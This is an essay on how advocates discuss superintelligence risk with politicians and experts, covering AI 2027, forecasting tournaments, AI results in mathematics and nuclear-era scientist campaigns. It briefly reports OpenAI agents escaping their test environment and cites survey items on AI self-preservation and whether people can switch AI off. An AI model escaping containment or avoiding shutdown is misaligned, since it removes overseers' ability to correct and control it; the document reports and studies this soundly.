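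On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point and that Britain would seek an international agreement to control it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office at some stage, but that doesn't show the briefing led to the speech. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham cited the judgement of the government's own AI Security Institute. The escape of OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation had also made the subject hard to ignore.

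ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who can raise a subject but don't run the government. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Ministers therefore seldom heard ControlAI's case directly. This doesn't prove undue influence, since ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

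### What J. D. Vance took from "AI 2027"

Officials sometimes read long works about superintelligence. In May 2025, a few weeks after *AI 2027* was published, US vice president J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Vance hadn't listened to the episode of Douthat's podcast that featured one of its authors, so the text reached him when the interview did not. Eli Lifland, another author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a story partly because it feels more real than an abstract argument and makes people want to read to the end.

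The forecast's effect is less clear. Its timetable was rapid, but in the same interview Vance said he expected a fairly slow pace of change, in which truck drivers would keep their jobs and get more sleep. He worried more about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

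Readers disagree about whether this was a success. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* concludes that if the forecast was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. A commenter replied that American officials had thought about technology in terms of beating China for over a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president considered a pause at all. In *AI #117*, Zvi interprets Vance's answer as willingness to pause if China did the same. That reading is generous, since Vance never said so, but he objected to pausing alone, and a joint pause would address that objection.

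Vance's later remarks express both support for fast AI development and worry about AI. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports him telling the broadcaster Glenn Beck that keeping America's lead over China is critical. By September 2026 he was speaking of "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes him telling AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. Nobody can say how much *AI 2027* influenced these remarks, because nobody recorded his views before he read it, and by then he had heard a great deal about AI from other people.

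### Whether voters follow politicians

Some advocates seek politicians' support in the hope that voters will follow. Experiments show that a politician's stated position, which political scientists call an elite cue, can change opinions. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), Broockman and Butler worked with American state legislators who sent constituents letters with randomly varied content. Constituents often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it.

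In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope made use of Donald Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue. They told some survey respondents that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics. Few people know much about superintelligence, so cues like these might strongly influence their views on it.

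So far, Republican voters have not simply followed Trump on AI. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But the October ABC poll found a clear party gap on extinction risk, and no one knows how worried Republicans would be if Trump had never called the danger a hoax. Republican voters also hear conflicting messages, because Vance, Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon have all expressed unease.

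Sympathetic Republicans also matter for their votes in Congress. Wiblin points out that an AI bill would normally need 60 senators to pass, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. In about its first nine months in Washington, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress in person, plus staff from more than 90 offices.

### Warnings that encouraged AI development

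A powerful person who believes superintelligence is coming may decide to build it first, and this has probably happened more than once. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Both men had publicly called AI a grave danger and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They founded OpenAI with others that December.

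Altman later said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI development, partly by getting many of its builders interested. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and the founders also had scientific and commercial motives. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and would have continued without OpenAI. The warnings helped bring in money, talent and at least one more competitor, though they probably didn't create the race.

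Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies would compete on safety. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts that by September 2026 he had concluded this was not enough and called for a slowdown.

The equivalent worry about governments centres on "Situational Awareness", a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must stay ahead of China. He also warned that nobody yet knew how to control superintelligent systems. Readers could easily take away only the part about China. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the essay's readers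 included Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter.

There is little evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay changed policy. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, well before he wrote it. At most, he gave officials who already wanted to compete a more urgent reason to do so.

*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the forecast has the same problem. In the story, the Chinese AI always has the wrong goals and only the American one might have the right ones, so making AI safe and beating China become the same task. *AI 2027* says it is predicting these events, not recommending them. But Vance's answer to Douthat shows how readily a reader in government thinks of the race with China, and a story about that race won't discourage this.

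One reply from advocates is that silence would not have prevented the race, because AI was going to attract money as soon as it worked. Without the warnings, the same companies might have had leaders who cared less about safety. This is plausible but can't be tested, and Amodei's change of mind suggests that careful leaders are not enough when their rivals keep going.

A better reply is that people who respond by racing have accepted only half the argument. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first doesn't win. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about military planning, makes this point by distinguishing the race between America and China from the race towards superintelligence itself. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, also insists that superintelligence would threaten every country, wherever it was built. To check whether an official has understood this,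 a speaker can ask what would happen if the official's own side built it first.

Bostrom's early readers included people who had not yet thought of founding an AI company. Unlike in 2015, the companies and governments that could build superintelligence now know about it, so another article or briefing is unlikely to start a new race. Silence would mostly leave the subject to people who want to develop AI faster. But a warning can still make an existing race worse, particularly if it reaches military officials who had paid little attention to AI.

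That risk grows as the subject moves into national security. The Jakarta Post argues that governments accept economic costs more readily for security than for ordinary technology policy, which would help those who want restrictions. But defence ministries also exist to keep their country from being the weaker one. Sobel's bill tries to address this by combining a domestic ban with a duty to seek an international one. An official who shares Vance's fear of pausing alone can support seeking the international ban without first agreeing to the domestic one.

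Researchers could adapt the op-ed experiment to test how officials react to warnings about superintelligence. They could give some policy professionals a warning that dwells on its power, and others one that also explains why whoever builds it might lose control of it. Ten days later, they could ask both groups whether their country should speed up, slow down or seek an agreement with its rivals.

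## Discussing AI risk with experts in other fields

A specialist in another field can follow the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, find no mistake in it and still not believe it. Even weeks of explanation seem to help less than advocates hope. But since 2025, AI has begun to solve problems in some specialists' own fields. This has led many of them to change their minds about what AI can do, though not necessarily about whether it is dangerous.

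### Why careful people remain unmoved

People who reason equally well can start from different assumptions about progress. An economic historian may rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform factories, and many predicted catastrophes never came. An AI safety researcher thinks instead about how a particular kind of system would behave if someone built it. Superintelligence has no close precedent, so neither can easily show that the other is using the wrong method.

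People who start with very different estimates of the risk can still be far apart after seeing the same good evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both learn something that is twice as likely to happen if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds. The worried person goes from 1:3 to 2:3, or 40%, and the sceptic from 1:999 to 2:999, or 0.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

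Fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. A medical researcher expects a controlled trial, and a mathematician expects a proof. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so the argument for AI risk rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, with some support from how current systems behave.

Terms that have other meanings in an expert's field add to the difficulty. To an economist, an "agent" is anyone who makes decisions, and to a political scientist, "alignment" may mean an alliance. Many specialists have also seen outsiders misunderstand their subject, so they hesitate to judge someone else's. If they defer to AI researchers instead, they find that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the risk. A campaigner may mistake "I don't know enough to say" for scepticism, though it is a reasonable answer.

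### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, tested whether debate would bring experts and skilled forecasters closer to agreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, usually over a year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

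The experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters at 9%. The gap was proportionally larger for extinction caused by AI, which the AI experts put at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. About four in ten experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with fewer than one in ten superforecasters, so the experts were not all outsiders to the subject.

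The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. In September 2025 the institute checked the predictions about AI progress, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On four of these measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts about 25%. Both groups had expected slower progress. But people whose short-term forecasts were accurate were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others, so the check doesn't settle who was right about the danger.

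### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, the institute looked for the source of the disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the attempt. In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events that would change their minds. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

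| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 25% | 0.1% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Each group moved towards the other by about a fifth of its own starting estimate, which left the gap almost as wide as before. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding and lack of effort did not explain the gap. The journalist Matthews argues that a lack of information does not explain it either, because people who simply lacked the facts would have moved further after so much exposure to opposing views.

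Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions participants found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in 2026 did some but not all of what the question describes.

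The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term and how the world works in general. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics expected society to adapt, thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and wanted strong evidence before abandoning base rates. The worried group thought a more capable system with the wrong goals could overcome such obstacles.

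80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the thousand-year estimates, which are much closer together. They suggest that many sceptics doubted the timing more than the possibility. However, the thousand-year question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being, so the longer period isn't the only reason for the higher figures.

Participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they may be more stubborn than a typical economist or doctor. Changing minds may also be too strict a test of such a project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because both sides had come to see when each theory applied.

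Asking this kind of sceptic what they expect over the next century will probably be more productive than describing another experiment on current AI. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that most root disagreements on Lex Fridman's podcast were about causes and forecasts.

### AI experts and the language of AI safety

Unfamiliar terms may matter even within the field of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for someone's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.) The results apply to economists or doctors only by analogy, because those specialists know much less about AI.

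Many of the experts did not know basic terms from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek survival and resources, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, but Field's summary incorrectly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

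People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The experiment in the same survey gives little support to that explanation. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings:

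- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI might pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a dramatic near future
- a *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, which served as the neutral comparison because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

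Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no reading clearly worked better than another. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The readings also took only a few minutes, so the experiment didn't test what a proper course on the subject would do.

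Another likely explanation for the link between knowledge and worry is that the sample included AI safety researchers. They made up about 9% of it, and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. Their job involves both knowing the terms and worrying about the risk, so they could account for much of the correlation. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned a great deal about the subject, but their views hardly changed.

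The answers by profession are more helpful. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
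| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics were nearly as willing as safety researchers to expect an AI system to have a drive for self-preservation. The two groups differed much more on whether people could switch such a system off. Someone explaining the danger to AI experts should therefore probably spend less time on why a system might try to preserve itself and more on why people might be unable to switch it off.

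Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth held both views. A request for a signature gives them little opportunity to express both.

### When AI solves the expert's own problem

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have seen the clearest demonstration of what AI can do. In July 2025, several AI models each solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone then began experimenting with them and found they could help with new research. They could try the models on problems they knew well and check the answers themselves, without trusting a company or following an argument about the future.

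Expert opinion then changed within months. Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 post by Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, or how hard problems are for computers. Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper. In a February 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), his colleague Lance Fortnow compared AI to a graduate student early in their career. Fortnow agreed with the mathematician Martin Hairer that no language model had yet produced a genuinely new idea, but added that a few months earlier he would have said AI had never proved a new theorem.

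On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 10%, at about three hours each. One of the solved problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on it since about 2009.

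AI results in a person's own specialty seem to make a stronger impression than equally famous ones in other fields. In August 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem that the complexity theorist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a student. Yuen had admired earlier AI solutions, but in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) he writes that the new batch "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not".

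*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, in which 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, an Indian report on the survey, only 9% said it had risen, and 76.5% felt less motivated to do research. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

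A demonstration doesn't convince everyone. One respondent had tried AI, found it "deeply incompetent at original research" and suspected that colleagues who praised it were being modest about their own work. A demonstration also shows only what AI can do now. At a mathematics congress in July, several mathematicians told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would not be good at inventing new theories. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, replied that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research.

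### From capable to dangerous

Someone can accept that AI is extremely capable without thinking it could cause human extinction. Proving a theorem shows that a system can reason about mathematics, but not that it has harmful goals or that people would be unable to correct it.

Brandenberger and colleagues published about 120 written answers, a randomly chosen half of those they received. Around seven mention extinction or human survival. One respondent found it hard to worry about whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years while wondering "whether there will be people to do math". Another felt like a dinosaur worrying that the meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach. Most of the other respondents wrote about jobs, funding, credit for discoveries and the loss of understanding.

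The small number doesn't mean the rest were unconcerned, because the questions were about mathematics. In the multiple-choice part, AI's implications beyond mathematics were among the worries that enthusiasts and critics agreed on most. But the survey can't show that mathematical results made anyone fear extinction, because it opened nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his resignation may have influenced the answers.

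Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and he wanted to use the publicity from his medal to direct others into the field. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool but wants fellow mathematicians to protect what matters in their field before AI destroys it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), concern about confusing AI-generated results helped lead in June to the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed. Like most people, many mathematicians will evidently organise in response to a threat to their profession.

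Aaronson goes further and wants mathematicians to press AI companies to control the pace of progress and prevent a catastrophe. But his case is weak evidence that demonstrations persuade people of the danger, because he had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022. Fortnow has accepted a long series of AI results without making the danger a central concern. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he mentions the fear that AI "might rise up against us" only in passing. He is also still sceptical that AI will soon prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He believes the conjecture but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

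After AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI (quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected the proof in 2035, so the result is a good reason to take fast progress seriously. But Yudkowsky's argument is about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and a mathematician who accepts it still needs the separate argument about goals and control to see why it might be dangerous.

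### A partial parallel among economists

Economists have had no demonstration as clear as the one in mathematics. A computer can't check a growth forecast the way it can check a proof. Many social scientists have used AI without relying on it heavily. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

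Some economists also separate capability from danger. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The next year he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. These positions are compatible because someone can expect little from current AI and still oppose building a far more powerful kind.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones assumed much more capable AI and asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for very fast growth. His answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. Under one common assumption, a total risk of about one in three is worth accepting. If extra wealth loses value faster, the acceptable risk falls to a few per cent. Jones's work shows what a specialist can add, because he identified an assumption that largely determines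 the answer but that people arguing about AI rarely state.

### Asking for help instead of agreement

Asking specialists for help rather than agreement can let them stay within what they know, instead of putting their reputation behind a conclusion they can't fully check. An economist can say whether companies would evade a proposed safety rule without having a view on extinction. A doctor can explain why hospital staff fail to report near misses, and whether a reporting system for AI incidents would have the same problem.

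Specialists can also find errors. One of Field's participants objected that the assigned reading naively extrapolated a trend, and that the same method would predict impossibly small transistors. This criticism is useful because advocates need a reason to think the trend will continue long enough to matter. If they dismiss the objection as resistance, they lose a chance to fix a weak argument or explain a strong one better. Outside critics are especially valuable because many of the people who assess AI systems know the people who build them.

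Mathematicians have already given this kind of help with AI's results. A computer had checked OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but at first no one understood it. Moshkovitz spent weeks studying it with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who first proposed the conjecture, and then gave talks explaining the main ideas. Other theorists used their knowledge of universities to propose that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them. An outsider might not have realised how badly large numbers of AI-written papers would distort hiring.

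An advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten advised OpenAI on how to release its results responsibly. After the October release, the group stated that it was not endorsing how OpenAI had obtained them. Experts who advise on AI risk may want to make a similar statement, since companies and campaigners both have an interest in presenting advice as support.

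No one has tested whether asking for help makes specialists more willing to engage than asking for agreement. The adversarial collaboration does show that specialists can help without being persuaded, because its sceptics helped identify which future events would be worth watching. But the request for help has to be genuine. If organisers ignore unwelcome findings, or ask specialists to sign a statement at the end of the meeting, the specialists will reasonably conclude that the organisers wanted their agreement.

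## How scientists enlisted other experts in the nuclear debate

In 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began to warn people outside physics about it. Over the next four decades, they and later campaigners sought help from politicians, dentists, doctors, biologists and Soviet colleagues. They were most successful at recruiting other professions when they asked each one a question from its own field. It is much harder to show that these allies changed what governments did.

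### A secret report in 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan.

The 1945 Franck Report disclaimed authority on international policy, but most of its argument was about that subject. It expected other nations to overcome America's head start in three or four years, however well America kept its secrets. The timing was right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The report argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for a ban on nuclear weapons, and that even if a ban was impossible, it made no sense to start the arms race early by proving that the bomb worked.

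Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote in a cover note that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. On 1 June, Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

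The museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw the report. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) says he responded by consulting a panel of four eminent physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Either way, the government had expert advisers who disagreed with Franck's group, and secrecy laws prevented the group from recruiting anyone outside the project. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later compared the experience to being surrounded by a soundproof wall.

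### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public, and the May-Johnson bill soon gave them a reason to. The bill, which President Truman backed in October 1945, would have allowed military officers to run a powerful atomic energy commission and threatened scientists with prison for revealing secrets. The scientists wanted civilian control, freer research and international control of atomic weapons.

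*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the project's four main sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a labour federation among the scientists' allies. The scientists also offered lessons, and a special Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, spent most of November and December learning about nuclear physics and its possible uses.

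Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November, and in August 1946 he signed a law that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. Good evidence links this change to the campaign. The bill's sponsor had planned only one day of hearings, the scientists won a second, and Truman became convinced that the bill went against expert opinion. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, also says that Congress rejected the bill because of an argument the scientists had pressed.

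The victory was incomplete because the law gave the armed forces a liaison committee and let the president hand weapons over to them. The historian Boyer (1998) says in *Fallout* that the law created only "the appearance of civilian control".

### Why international control failed

The scientists did not get international control, and Boyer partly blames their use of fear. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little". Boyer argues that frightened Americans turned to a bigger arsenal for safety, which helps explain why they overwhelmingly supported the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, similarly wrote in 1951 that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

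A national survey from August 1946, reported by Eberhart (1947), doesn't fit this explanation well. Nearly everyone had heard of the bomb, but half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted being worried. Most respondents opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, and distrust of the Soviet Union was widespread. Fear may have grown after the Soviet test in 1949, but in 1946 that distrust was probably a bigger obstacle than fear.

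The survey also found that people could accept a fact without applying it. Most opponents of United Nations control had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb, yet many still wanted to protect its secret. Franck's group had expected that once Americans understood such weapons, they would support any attempt to prevent their use.

Smithsonian magazine (2023) blames the scientists for nearly the opposite reason, that they did not fully support their own public campaign. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither shows that a better campaign would have brought Truman and Stalin to an agreement.

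### Fallout and baby teeth

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over almost 8,000 square miles. Fazzi recounts that the ash reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died within months. Further tests sent radioactive material around the world, so people far from any war had reason to worry about their food.

They worried most about strontium 90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium in the body. It fell with the rain onto pasture, entered cows' milk and collected in children's bones. Experts disagreed about how much harm it did. Many geneticists thought no dose of radiation was safe, while a number of radiologists, some with ties to the government's Atomic Energy Commission, thought small doses were probably safe.

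Nearly 2,000 scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's 1957 petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He later took it to the United Nations, and Oregon State University's *Peace* links it to his Nobel Peace Prize. The petition showed that many scientists wanted a ban, but it gave parents no information about how much strontium 90 their children had absorbed.

In 1958 the plant physiologist Barry Commoner, the pathologist Walter Bauer and others in St Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information, which set out to measure how much strontium 90 children were taking in. Boyer credits one of its vice-presidents, the paediatrician Alfred Schwartz, with the idea of collecting baby teeth. These teeth form around the time of birth, so they preserve a record of the strontium 90 a child took in early in life, and they can be collected when they fall out years later.

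Parents sent in the teeth, and each child received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". According to Washington University, the survey's advisers included the deans of both local dental schools, a biochemist and several children's doctors. The committee had collected more than 80,000 teeth by 1962. Results released that year showed 14 times as much strontium 90 in the teeth of children born in 1957 as in those of children born in 1949.

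The survey of children's teeth turned a distant danger into a problem dentists knew how to investigate. They could help measure strontium without having an opinion on Soviet intentions or the merits of a treaty. However, the teeth showed how much strontium children had absorbed but not whether it had made them ill, so the survey could not settle the dispute between the geneticists and the radiologists.

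### How much the teeth contributed to the test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) gives the survey much of the credit, saying the St Louis committee's work "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign it. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) say only that the survey "played a role" in the treaty's ratification.

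The evidence better supports the more cautious claim. The physician Eric Reiss presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty, but only after governments had negotiated it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* says Kennedy cited the findings when he signed the treaty, but he may have done so because they changed his mind or because they helped him defend a decision he had already made.

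The survey's most striking result also came too late to influence the treaty. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium 90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The children born in 1963 still had those teeth when the treaty was signed.

The Public Health Service had also monitored milk since 1958, and in 1959 researchers at Columbia University reported that strontium 90 in young children's bones had doubled in 1957. Boyer considers public fear of fallout crucial to the treaty, which is plausible, but the evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the tooth measurements from that of the milk and bone measurements or the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

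Fallout got people interested in nuclear weapons, but their interest declined once the problem seemed solved. The 1963 test ban treaty moved tests underground without ending them, and both sides kept their arsenals. Boyer reports that activism then fell sharply, partly because the most visible harm had gone. People who had joined the campaign to keep fallout out of children's milk had much less reason to continue.

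### Private talks at Pugwash

The physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell started the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs in the 1950s so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss nuclear weapons. Participants attended as individuals and often avoided publicity. They could speak more frankly than diplomats, and some had access to senior officials at home.

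One of their main subjects was missile defence. American participants argued that a system for shooting down missiles could make both countries less safe. If one side could block the other's retaliation, it might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defence. Soviet participants did not accept this argument at first, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such systems.

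The political scientist Matthew Evangelista looked for evidence of Pugwash's influence in Moscow's archives, including those of the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry. He concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and doctors mattered to Soviet arms control. Many others regard their influence as negligible and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War. *The End of the Cold War* (Abrams, 2001), a favourable review of Evangelista's book, calls the emphasis on Reagan's hard line part of a "conservative mythology".

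Internal Soviet government records are better evidence than the memories of Western activists, but they are also biased. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista singles out a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable. Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to exaggerate what the conferences had achieved. Both governments also had other reasons to limit missile defences, which were expensive and unreliable.

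Critics also doubted that the participants were independent. American opponents called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners said it served Western imperialism. The Chinese government controlled its delegation, and the American delegation was at times in close touch with the White House. These ties made the participants less independent, but could also make them more useful, because scientists needed access to their governments to pass arguments on to them.

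Japanese participants had a different complaint. They wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but in the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates assumed that both countries would keep enough to deter an attack. Pugwash may have influenced governments more easily because it asked them to manage their arsenals rather than give them up.

### Doctors and a war they could not treat

American doctors were at first more useful to the government than to its critics. In the late 1940s, physicists supporting international control got little response from medical leaders, although psychologists endorsed much of their programme. The young doctor David Bradley's widely read book, *No Place to Hide*, described radiation at the Pacific tests, but medical journals ignored or dismissed it. Bradley told Boyer that no medical group had invited him to lecture.

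Officials asked doctors how to prepare for casualties, a question doctors were used to answering. Medical societies organised courses on treating radiation sickness and stockpiled blood plasma. Staff working for New York City's hospitals commissioner planned emergency stations, each with a lantern, six sheets and a pint of whiskey. Most of this work rested on the assumption that good planning would let medicine cope with an atomic war.

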